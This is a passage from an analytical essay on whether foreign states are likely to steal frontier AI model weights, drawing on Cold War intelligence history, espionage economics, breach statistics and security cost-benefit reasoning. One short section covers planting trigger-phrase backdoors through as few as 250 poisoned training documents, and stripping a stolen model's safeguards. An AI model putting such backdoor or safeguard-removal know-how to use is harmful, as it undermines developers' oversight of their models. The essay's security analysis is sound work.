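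The conclusion that an adversary has no hostile intent can seem safe for a long time. Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons after the Cold War ended in 1991, but for years many Western governments worried little about them because they thought Russia was no longer hostile. Few of those governments still thought so after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The opposite argument is that a state with no motive today may acquire one tomorrow. That is true of every state and every target, so it can't show that any particular theft is likely. The argument becomes useful when the person making it names a change that others can check, as Lohn does. One of his reasons weakened in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, but a foreign government can now learn much more about such models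 without stealing one. His other reasons would weaken if developers fixed the flaws on their lists or Chinese models caught up, and would strengthen if American companies began keeping their best models to themselves.

Motives can also change faster than defences. Lohn's reasons depend largely on events of the previous year, whereas RAND expects that some SL5 measures could take years to put in place.

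## What it means when no intrusion has been found

When nobody has found a theft, a sceptic may conclude that none happened, while someone who fears theft may reply that the thief was too skilled to get caught. This is hard to dismiss, because skilled intruders do stay hidden, and Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for at least five years. But it can also turn a lack of evidence into grounds for suspicion. A group of American experts argued similarly in 1976.

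### Team B and the missing submarine detector

By the mid-1970s conservatives were accusing the CIA, with some reason, of underestimating Soviet forces. In 1966 the intelligence agencies had forecast 800 to 1,200 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1976, but the actual number was about 1,600, according to Raymond Garthoff's chapter *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* (CIA). George Bush, then the CIA's director, let three panels of outsiders examine the secret evidence. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It had at most twelve weeks. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), openly states that the organisers picked members who already took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

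One of the report's papers dealt with American missile submarines, which are safe from surprise attack as long as nobody can find them in the open ocean. Navies mostly find submarines by listening for them, but Soviet scientists were also working on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or magnetic effects. The official 1975 estimate gave the Soviets little chance of success within ten years.

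Team B pointed out that the Soviets badly wanted to find these submarines and had spent heavily on the new methods since the mid-1960s. After so much effort, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems in secret and would deploy more. Another explanation was that the research hadn't worked, as the official estimates had led readers to expect.

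Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official, ridiculed this argument in an article reprinted in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994). She said Team B treated its failure to find a system as evidence that there could well be one. This is fair to the passage, but it leaves out Team B's next point, that nobody could forecast Soviet success with any assurance until experts had reviewed all the evidence, much of which the US Navy kept to itself. Team B insisted only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero.

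Later evidence counted against a secret breakthrough. *A Possible Change in Soviet Views on the Prospects for Anti-Submarine Warfare* (McConnell, 1985) found that Soviet writings from 1979 and 1980 implied no significant breakthrough between 1981 and 1985, although by 1982 the writers had become more hopeful. They would hardly have written this way if their navy had solved the problem before 1976. In 1993 Eleanor Chelimsky of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told the Senate committee that American missile submarines were even harder to detect than people generally understood.

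The Soviets did develop a detector that didn't rely on sound. International Business Times UK describes a device that sensed a submarine's wake and reportedly helped the Soviets trail an American submarine for six days. Team B was therefore right to take the research seriously. But following a submarine is much easier than finding one in an ocean, and the doubts in the official estimate were mainly about whether the Soviets could find one.

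Opinions of the exercise still differ. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome, though it found some technical criticisms valid and did not judge whose estimates were right. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks as Americans do. Mirror-imaging was a real weakness in the official estimates, but correcting it did not make Team B's forecasts accurate. Team B thought the Soviets might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but Cahn puts the actual number at 235.

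### What silence does to a probability

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much silence should count. For an AI laboratory with no publicly reported break-in, the rule is:

P(penetrated | silence) = P(silence | penetrated) × P(penetrated) ÷ P(silence)

The vertical bar means "given". P(silence) is the overall chance of hearing nothing, whether or not intruders got in.

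If intruders have penetrated 30 of 100 laboratories and each penetration becomes public with probability 0.4, the public will hear of 12 on average. Assuming for now that there are no false alarms, the other 88 laboratories will have no reported penetration, though intruders have penetrated 18 of them. An outsider should therefore put the chance that any one of the 88 has been penetrated at 18 ÷ 88, or about 20 percent, down from 30.

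Now suppose that a penetration becomes public with probability 0.05. On average 28.5 penetrated laboratories stay silent, so the estimate is 28.5 ÷ 98.5, or about 29 percent. Silence then offers almost no reassurance, but it still doesn't make a penetration more likely. Even if intruders were impossible to detect, the estimate would stay at 30 percent.

Silence raises the estimate only if laboratories without intruders report break-ins more often than laboratories with them. Suppose 20 percent of the 70 unpenetrated laboratories report a break-in by mistake, and only 5 percent of the 30 penetrated ones report anything. Then 56 unpenetrated and 28.5 penetrated laboratories are silent, and the estimate for a silent laboratory rises from 30 percent to about 34 percent. This could happen if intruders switched off the alarms, or if careful laboratories kept intruders out but reported more false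 alarms, while careless ones noticed nothing. Anyone who treats silence as a sign of intrusion needs evidence of something like this. Team B had no such evidence, since a Soviet navy without a working detector would not have shown more signs of having one than a navy that had one.

The argument about skill is partly right. Suppose that skilled and clumsy intruders each carried out half of the 30 penetrations, and that the public hears about 5 percent of the skilled ones and 75 percent of the clumsy ones. The average is still 40 percent, so 18 penetrations remain hidden, but skilled intruders carried out about 14 of them. If a silent laboratory has an intruder, there is now a 79 percent chance that the intruder is skilled, up from 50 percent. But the chance that the laboratory has an intruder at all has still fallen from 30 percent to 20.

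Silence is also stronger evidence against a penetration the longer it lasts, provided that somebody keeps looking. If a penetration has a 5 percent chance of becoming public each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it stays secret for ten years is about 60 percent. Ten years of silence would therefore lower the estimated chance of a penetration from 30 percent to about 20, the same drop as after one year of silence if the yearly chance of disclosure were 40 percent.

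### How soon victims find intruders

These calculations depend on the chance that a penetration becomes public, which nobody has measured for AI companies. The nearest statistics are on dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside a system before being discovered. In cases that Mandiant, now part of Google, investigated during 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*). It was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*.

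Someone stealing model weights would probably behave more like a spy than a typical criminal. The median stay was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Koreans who get remote jobs at foreign companies. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a back door installed on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software, stayed for nearly 400 days.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of the cases, up from 43 percent in 2024, and learned of the break-in from an outside organisation in 34 percent. In most of the remaining cases, the attackers probably announced the break-in, as extortionists do but spies don't. According to longform.social, the median time to discovery was 25 days when an outsider raised the alarm and nine days when the victim did.

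Mandiant can measure dwell time only for intrusions that somebody has found, so we cannot conclude from its figures that half of all intrusions come to light within two weeks. Suppose victims find 60 of 100 intrusions after ten days each, and nobody finds the other 40. The measured median dwell time is ten days. If investigators later found the other 40, each after 400 days, the median would still be ten days, but the average would rise from 10 days to 166.

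For the same reason, a rising figure doesn't necessarily mean that defences are getting worse. Mandiant attributes the latest rise to a group of intruders who stay hidden for longer. But dwell times would also rise if investigators got better at finding old break-ins.

Many companies keep logs for only 90 days. At least half of the espionage cases lasted 122 days or more, so a company with 90-day logs would already have lost the record of how those intruders got in.

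### Four reasons for silence

Silence can mean that nobody tried to break in, that somebody tried and failed, that somebody succeeded unnoticed, or that people know about a break-in but have not disclosed it. The table divides up the 88 silent laboratories from the earlier example, again with invented numbers.

| What happened | Laboratories | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried | 45 | The government that might have tried |
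| An attempt failed | 25 | The attacker, and the laboratory if it noticed |
| An intruder succeeded unnoticed | 12 | The intruder |
| The victim knows but has not told the public | 6 | The victim, and perhaps its government |

A failed attempt to break into a laboratory suggests that its defences work, but also that an adversary wants to steal from it. If companies published the serious attempts they had stopped, outsiders could better judge how much a foreign government wants their models. Otherwise the public cannot tell whether there have been 25 failed attempts or none.

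Victims sometimes keep break-ins quiet. OpenAI, for example, told its staff but not the public about a breach in 2023. A short delay in disclosure can be sensible while a company removes the intruder. A government may keep quiet for much longer if it learned of the theft from a spy it wants to protect.

### Making silence more informative

If every victim that knew of a break-in had to tell the public, the six secret cases in the table would become public. That would leave 12 hidden penetrations among 82 silent laboratories, or about 15 percent. To lower that figure further, investigators would have to search networks for intruders without waiting for an alarm. If they found half of the remaining 12 and the companies disclosed them, the figure would fall to 6 in 76, or about 8 percent.

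A hunt that finds nothing is reassuring only if the hunters would probably have found an intruder. A company can test this by hiring other specialists to break in secretly and leave harmless traces. If the hunters detect five out of ten such break-ins, they have roughly an even chance of finding an intruder of similar skill. A leading state's hackers may be better than the hired ones, so the chance of finding them could be lower.

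Independent auditors can help by checking that the company keeps its logs long enough, follows up on alerts and reports its test results honestly. An auditor who checks only whether the right security policies exist learns little about whether anyone has broken in.

The reporting duties that cover AI developers in 2026 are much narrower than the one imagined above:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a quiet theft by a spy would probably not qualify. The act does not require an independent security audit.
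- The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. A voluntary code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, but the report does not have to be public.
- Since 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose a cyberattack publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can delay this for reasons of national security or public safety. The rule applies to listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta but not to private ones, and a very large company might decide that the theft of one model was not material.

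All three duties begin only after the company knows something has happened. A company that keeps poor logs and never hunts for intruders will have less to report, and outsiders can't tell its silence from a well-defended company's. Outsiders should therefore ask how hard the company has looked and whether it would have to publish what it found.

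## What a thief gains from stolen technology and from model weights

A company that knows a foreign state has copied its best model must still estimate the last two terms in the formula for expected loss, which are whether the thief can use the file and how much harm that would do. Lindsay doubted that China profits much from what it steals, and other researchers have tested similar doubts about weapons and industrial secrets. Their findings apply only partly to AI, because model weights already work when they are stolen, unlike an engine drawing, which is useless until somebody builds the engine.

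### What a thief needs to know already

In *Absorptive Capacity*, the management scholars Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title term for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the company already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned Lisp much more effectively than students who hadn't. Similarly, companies that do their own research make better use of other people's. Hiring one expert isn't enough, because their colleagues also need some background to understand what the expert tells them.

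If this is right, stealing can't fully replace research. A company that stopped its own work and relied on stolen results would gradually lose the ability to understand them.

*From Exploitation to Innovation* (Lindsay and Cheung, 2015) applies the idea to Chinese hacking in three steps: hackers acquire the data, institutions absorb it, and companies use it to compete. Some of the value can be lost at each step. If half the remaining value were lost each time, the thief would end up with an eighth of what the data was worth.

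Chinese planners have tried to reduce those losses. Cheung (2014), in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Research*, describes an official strategy to "introduce, digest, absorb, and re-innovate" foreign technology. According to a 2006 assessment, China had about 400 centres with 50,000 staff to analyse and pass on technical information, most of it from published sources. Cheung thinks foreign technology has helped parts of China's defence industry advance by one or two generations since the 1990s. The greatest help came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when China gained access to its arms factories and to its engineers, whom hackers can't bring back along with the documents they copy.

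### From battleships to stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each extra component may fail to work with the rest. Copying a combat aircraft therefore takes far more laboratories, specialised machinery and skilled workers than it once did. More of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and documents don't fully convey it.

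They compare two attempts at copying. The first was Germany's attempt to match *Dreadnought*, a battleship Britain commissioned in 1906 that was so powerful it made all others obsolete. Germany had been building warships for only slightly more than ten years, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. It still caught up within three to five years, partly by using the skills of its steel and chemical industries. At Jutland in 1916, the two fleets had similar hit rates, 2.45 percent for British shells and 2.3 percent for German shells.

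China had more help when it tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Between 2007 and 2011 its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for stealth fighters. China also obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, hired former Western engineers and bought foreign engines to study. It began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017. According to Gilli and Gilli, the J-20 was still easier to detect than the F-22, and China couldn't make a suitable engine for it despite spending about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015.

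The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that a Soviet physicist published an explanation in 1962 of how to reduce radar reflections. The difficulty is in manufacturing a stealth aircraft, because three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the effect.

Even a country that once made something can lose the knowledge needed to make it again. The United States needed about ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

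A missing tool can also stop a thief. The Soviet Union learned from American spies how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. The Soviets later bought better machines illegally from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company. A thief that lacks only a machine may be able to smuggle one in, while one that lacks experience may need decades to catch up.

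### How far the argument goes

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated Gilli and Gilli's article in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the same journal, to which Gilli and Gilli also contributed. Michael Horowitz had earlier warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial technology. Gilli and Gilli argue instead that weapons now need equipment and skills that civilian industry doesn't have. Their argument is convincing for fighter engines but much less so for AI, since armies and spies can use much the same models as companies.

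In an interview with Gady of The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli said the most common objection was that a state can copy anything if it wants to badly enough. He replied that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and the engines still exploded in ground tests. Gady raised a different objection, that China doesn't need to match expensive American weapons if it can destroy them with cheap missiles. Gilli called this a valid point but noted that China was also building aircraft carriers, fighters and submarines, which suggests it doesn't think missiles are enough.

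The J-20 shows that stolen designs aren't enough, but how much they helped is unclear because nobody knows how long China would have taken without them. When China began, it could make only Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Twenty years later it had a stealth fighter, though an inferior one, and the United States had taken about as long to develop the F-22. Gilli and Gilli also seem to understate how much money China saved. They conclude that it saved 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they give, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent. Their evidence ends in early 2019, and China has since built the J-20 in large numbers with Chinese engines.

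### When stealing paid

The most famous successful theft of technology is the Soviet theft of the American atomic bomb design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design. The Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949, and historians generally think that spying saved them a year or two. Soviet physicists were skilled enough to check the description and use it, but they still needed plutonium, and the Soviets had to build a reactor and a chemical plant to make it.

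The best evidence about ordinary industry comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used a database kept by the Stasi, the East German security ministry. It lists almost 190,000 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords describing each piece to match about 150,000 of them to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics.

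For each industry, Glitz and Meyersson calculated how productive West Germany was compared with East Germany, given the labour and capital each used. They found that the gap shrank more over the next three years in industries about which the Stasi had recently received more information. The Stasi may have sent spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, so in an earlier version of the paper (Glitz and Meyersson 2017) they looked separately at informants who were already in place in 1970, before the Stasi could have known which industries would do well later. The effect was at least as large. Information sent to East Berlin also had no clear effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and other Western countries, as one would expect if spying caused the East German gap to shrink.

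The 2020 paper estimates that without espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's by the end of the Cold War, which means spying raised it by about 15 percent (1 ÷ 0.867 = 1.15). The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. These figures depend a good deal on the method, since the 2017 version put the effect on productivity at only about 6 percent. Either gain is large compared with what the Stasi's foreign intelligence service seems to have spent. Its former head gave an annual operating budget of about 31 million marks, East and West German combined, though this probably leaves out a lot.

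Most of the stolen information was of little use. Stasi evaluators graded about 40 percent of it and rated only 2.8 percent of the graded items "very valuable". The gains came mainly from those items, so an estimate of harm based on the number of documents or terabytes stolen could be far too high or far too low.

Spying may also have weakened East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, though this may be partly because patenting a stolen invention is risky. In a simulation in the 2017 paper, East Germany does more of its own research when it can't spy, but the extra research makes up for only about a quarter of the lost productivity.

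The same paper found that spying helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to West Germany. The effect was about six times as large in the industries with the smallest gaps as in those with fairly large ones, and too small to detect in the industries furthest behind. Cohen and Levinthal would predict this pattern. It also partly explains why East Germany gained from spying while China struggled with fighter engines, since China started that work a long way behind.

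But stealing did not let East Germany catch up. In 1989 West German industry was still 189 percent more productive. In computers and electronics, the Stasi's main target, the gap grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989. Without spying it would have reached 562 percent.

### A large loss without an equal gain

A victim can lose far more than the thief gains. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) studied 164 publicly known cases of spying on American companies, 80 percent of which were meant to benefit China. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years. Companies that spies targeted unsuccessfully had no such fall, which is good evidence that the thefts caused the damage.

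The two economists also found that American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 percent over ten years, while Chinese exports showed no net gain. The known thefts alone are unlikely to have caused such a large fall, since spies may choose industries where foreign competition is already growing. Exports are also a poor measure of China's gains, because they leave out sales within China and anything its army used.

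The companies' losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a technology stays valuable for a long time. Leading AI companies spend heavily on research and replace their models often, so a stolen model would lose its value sooner than a stolen paint formula.

### A file that already works

Training a model takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, but running a stolen one takes much less. The weights file contains the finished result of the training, so the thief doesn't have to rebuild the model. A perfect copy will give the same answers as the original on suitable chips. China's difficulties with the J-20 fighter are therefore weak evidence that it couldn't use a stolen model.

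The thief does need enough memory to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in the file, takes up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) if each one takes up one byte. The chips that run the model have to hold all of it. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip sold since 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them fit in one server and together hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 gigabytes free after the model is loaded.

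The chips use the spare memory to keep track of each conversation. If a long conversation takes 10 gigabytes, the server can handle 12 at once, which could be enough for a small team of hackers or weapons researchers. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, adds that a thief could train away the model's safeguards, which someone using the developer's service can't do.

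Serving the public takes far more chips. If each server held a full copy of the model and handled 12 conversations, 10,000 simultaneous conversations would need 834 servers, or 6,672 chips. Good engineers could instead spread one copy over 64 chips, which would have about 9 terabytes of memory in total. After loading the model, they would have about 8 terabytes left, enough for roughly 800 conversations. Thirteen such groups, or 832 chips, would have enough memory for all 10,000. Both totals would be higher if they accounted for how fast the chips can produce answers. Still, the comparison shows that the software for serving a model can save thousands of chips, which matters to a thief who has few.

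A thief who took only the weights would lack that software. This would be a serious obstacle for a small criminal group but a minor one for China, whose companies already build and run large models and could probably adapt their existing software. Banerjee notes that the weights also reveal the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together.

A shortage of chips would limit China more, despite the smuggling that Lohn described. The US government had also recently allowed some chip sales to China, but in April 2026 the commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not bought any. China also can't use a chip to train its own models while that chip is running a stolen one.

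A thief also wouldn't make much money by selling access to the model. Banerjee argues that a state with fewer chips couldn't match the original developer's prices. Selling access would also risk exposing the theft, because a developer can train a model to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any service it suspects of using a stolen copy. Lohn cites research in which as few as 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant such a trigger. A thief might therefore let only its own staff use the model, but they would still have to worry about other hidden triggers.

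The developer will also go on to train a better model. The thief can adjust its copy for particular tasks, but the weights don't contain instructions for making the next model. But Banerjee suggests that if the developer had trained the model on internal documents, the thief might learn some of the company's methods by asking the model. A reader of the post doubted that developers train models on such documents.

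### Stealing the method instead

An algorithmic secret can improve every model the thief trains from then on, though unlike stolen weights, it doesn't give the thief a working model. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. A company with 50,000 chips could then train a model that would previously have needed 100,000. This would be especially valuable to a country that is short of chips.

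A secret can be short and still hard to use. A thief who steals the instruction "train on the hardest examples last" also has to know how to rank the examples, when to switch to the hard ones, and what to do if the model gets worse. The method's developers may have learned these things from dozens of failed attempts. A record of those failures could be worth stealing too, because it would save the thief from paying to repeat them.

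| What the thief takes | What it can do soon | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings of a fighter engine | Study the design | Special machinery, materials, test facilities and years of practice |
| Model weights | Run the model privately and remove its safeguards | Serving software, many more chips for mass use, and a way to train the next model |
| A training method | Test the method on its own models | Chips, data and researchers who can make the method work |

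Chinese AI companies probably have the researchers needed to use stolen technology. Lohn judged China to be only about half a year behind, and by Glitz and Meyersson's findings, a thief that close to its victim should be good at using what it steals. It also has less to gain, since it would probably have discovered many of the same methods itself within months.

Tacit knowledge may also become easier to steal. Lohn's example is the machines that print the most advanced chips. They are hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience. He argues that companies are now writing down more of such experience so that AI systems can use it, which also lets hackers steal it. For example, an AI developer might record its researchers' discussions and failed experiments for its own models to read. A thief who copied that archive might get what hundreds of researchers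 know, whereas Fuchs could pass on only what he knew himself. The difficulty of acquiring tacit knowledge, which Gilli and Gilli describe, would then protect companies less than it used to, although nobody has yet shown how much practical skill such records capture.

### When a stolen model is worth most

How much a thief would gain from stealing a model depends mainly on how soon the thief could get something as good without stealing. The model's training cost is a poor guide to that gain.

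Suppose downloadable models catch up with the best public model after six months, about the lag Lohn gave for Chinese models in general. If a thief copies a model on the day of its release and takes two months to get it running, the thief has four months before anyone can download an equally good one for free. Banerjee similarly argues that a foreign government might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but much less if it could soon download something nearly as good.

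A stolen model is worth more to the thief if the developer hasn't released it. If the developer keeps it private for three months and the thief copies it on the first day, the advantage lasts seven months instead of four. The thief also couldn't get access to the model by opening an account under a false name. Mythos was in this position for about two months in 2026, until Anthropic released a similar model to the public. A stolen copy without safeguards would have stayed useful to hackers after that.

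The most valuable model to steal would be one that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A thief who got the same benefit for six months would do 30 months' work, far more than the half-year by which China trails. Toner's distinction between a company's models and the means of making them would then matter less, because a thief could use the model to discover the methods.

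However, a thief is unlikely to get the full benefit if it is short of chips. Suppose that researchers spend half their time thinking and writing code, which the model speeds up fivefold, and the other half waiting for experiments to finish, which it doesn't speed up. Work that used to take 10 days now takes six, one of thinking and coding and five of waiting, so the thief does 10 months' work in six months. If researchers instead spent 90 percent of their time waiting, six months would yield only about six and a half months' work. Running the stolen model would also use some of the chips needed for experiments.

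The developer would also be using the model, probably with more chips, and its research would speed up at least as much as the thief's. The thief might therefore fall further behind even as its own research sped up. East Germany's electronics industry similarly gained a great deal from stolen technology and still lost ground to the West, though more slowly than it would have otherwise.

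## Planning for the worst and predicting the worst

An AI company has to design the building that will hold its models before it knows who will want to steal them. Its engineers have to choose an attacker to design against, and they often choose one stronger than they expect to face. That choice is a planning assumption, not a forecast of what will probably happen. People who warn about AI theft sometimes treat such an assumption as a forecast, often without noticing.

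### Why engineers assume a strong enemy

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military codes. The second, which Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* calls "still critically important", is that a code should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, provided the key stays secret. An army can change a key overnight, but needs much longer to teach everyone a new code.

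The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He admitted that codebreakers often don't know which method was used, but called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because somebody will eventually find out. He compared it to game theory, where a player looks for a strategy that works even if the opponent discovers it. The assumption did not imply that a particular enemy had already learned a particular code.

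Shannon also assumes a limit on the enemy, who knows the method but not the key. An enemy who knew both could read everything, whatever the design.

Nuclear regulators also limit the threats that power plants must plan for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to be able to defeat a specified attacker, called the "design basis threat". The public version describes well-trained people who carry automatic weapons, are willing to die and may have help from an employee. The commission keeps the details secret, and its rule includes no estimate of how likely such an attack is. Another rule exempts plant owners from defending against an enemy state, which is the government's job.

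AI companies may have to plan for the kind of attacker that nuclear plants can leave to the government to handle. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* specifies an attack operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data centre design that could protect models from the most advanced state attackers.

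Companies have good reasons to plan for a strong attacker. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that prepared only for publicly known attacks would be underprepared. Defences against a leading state also stop many criminals, because each of RAND's security levels includes all the measures from the levels below it.

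### What a safeguard is worth

Choosing a strong attacker doesn't settle how much to spend. For that, a company can use a simple rule. A safeguard is worth buying if:

cost < reduction in the probability of the loss × size of the loss

Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $10 billion, and the developer puts the chance of a theft over the next three years at 3 percent. A new security system that cut the chance to 2 percent would reduce the expected loss by $100 million (0.01 × $10 billion), so the developer should buy it if it costs less than that. The head of security can justify spending nearly $100 million without predicting a theft, since the chance of no theft is 97 percent even without the system.

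The rule also limits what the developer should spend. A perfect safeguard, which cut the chance of theft from 3 percent to zero, would be worth at most $300 million. Someone who treated the theft as certain would pay up to $10 billion for the same safeguard.

Exaggerations multiply here, as they do across the steps of a theft warning. A cautious developer that tripled its estimates of both the reduction and the loss would value the safeguard nine times too highly. It's better to put honest estimates into the rule, then add a margin for caution and state its size.

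A company and its country can also reach different answers. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies suffer only a fraction of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model. If the theft in the example would cost the rest of the country another $40 billion, the same one-point reduction would be worth $500 million in total, but only $100 million to the developer. The government might then have good reason to pay part of the cost.

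Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, estimates that full-scale data centres with the highest level of protection would cost tens of billions of dollars. If the extra security alone cost $20 billion and cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points, it would be worth buying only if a theft would cause a loss of more than $200 billion. A model that transformed a country's economy or armed forces might be worth that much, but few models would be.

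The rule assumes that the buyer cares only about average losses. A company that a theft would bankrupt might sensibly pay more, but the price should still depend on the probability. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, imagines people who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. That is a high price for an average loss of 90 cents, though a very cautious person might pay it. If they would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss, they are ignoring the probability, which is a hundred times smaller.

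Sunstein, a legal scholar, allows that people who can't assign any probability might do well to focus on the worst case. A company in that position can still calculate how much a safeguard must reduce the chance of theft to justify its cost. If the safeguard costs $100 million and the loss would be $10 billion, it must reduce the chance by at least one percentage point. Experts who can't agree whether the chance is 3 percent or 30 percent may still agree that the safeguard would reduce it by more than one point.

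### How the probability gets lost

An assumption can become a prediction in a few small steps. Here is an invented example:

1. If the company decides to protect its weights from a leading state, it will need an isolated network.
2. The company needs an isolated network to protect its weights from a leading state.
3. A leading state is coming for the company's weights.

The second sentence leaves out the decision, so a reader may assume somebody has already judged the danger serious. The third adds an attack that nobody had predicted.

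This happened to RAND's highest security level, SL5, in the talk *Security*, where it came to mean being "the priority target" of a state. In 2024 RAND had described only a system "protected from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". The speaker was using shorthand, and also helped write the *SL5 Standard*, which defines the level correctly.

Even a short account for general readers can state when the highest security level would be necessary. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports Nevo's view that a "Manhattan Project for AI" would need that level, SL5, only against a highly capable adversary with an AI project of its own, such as China.

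Other warnings are factual claims from the start. For example, War on the Rocks (2025), a website on defence and foreign policy, cites a report which found that Chinese intelligence capabilities "probably already provide access" to important intellectual property. Whoever makes that claim can't defend it as prudent planning and needs evidence that it is true.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and treat a planning assumption as a failed forecast. If engineers design a bridge to survive the worst flood in 500 years and no such flood arrives in the next ten years, they haven't been proved wrong. The same is true of a company that prepares for a leading state's hackers and is never attacked by them.

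### What worst-case reasoning leaves out

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) complains that imagining the worst is "only half of the cost-benefit equation". In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) write that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of measures against it. In terms of the rule above, such people overestimate the reduction in probability and may forget that the cost includes more than the purchase price.

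Strong security hurts an AI company in large part by slowing its research. The *SL5 Standard* would keep the most sensitive weights in tightly isolated systems, each within a single building, and limit how much data could leave over the network. Staff would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted drives. These restrictions might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. The highest level of security for research secrets that RAND described in 2026 would stop anyone from working in more than one of the most secret areas, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several.

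These costs can easily exceed the price of the equipment. If a company spends $5 billion a year on research and new restrictions make its staff 4 percent less productive, it loses about $200 million a year, or $600 million over three years. That is six times the value of the one-point reduction in the earlier example.

Strict security also increases suspicion of staff. RAND's two highest security levels for research secrets include surveillance of employees, reports on their personal relationships, limits on foreign travel and possibly on-site housing. Experts overwhelmingly told RAND that insiders and human spies were a primary risk, so some of this may be necessary. But it could drive away researchers a company needs, especially if managers suspect people because of where they were born. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage,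 after critics said it had encouraged suspicion of people with ties to China.

If a company reviews everything its staff publish and forbids them to discuss their work, independent researchers will also find it harder to check the safety of its models and its warnings about theft. During the missile gap, analysts outside the government used the Air Force's high figures partly because they could no longer see the CIA's lower ones. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers from its second level upwards, but this would help only if staff trusted it.

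Finally, worst-case thinking can add to the pressure to race. Schneier warns that it can cause "dangerous escalation", because people who believe that disaster is imminent won't wait for proof. An American official who was sure that China would soon steal the best models might push companies to build the next ones faster and spend less time testing them. Rushed companies also tend to neglect security, since time spent on it helps their competitors. This is plausible, but Schneier was writing about terrorism and war and gives no evidence about AI.

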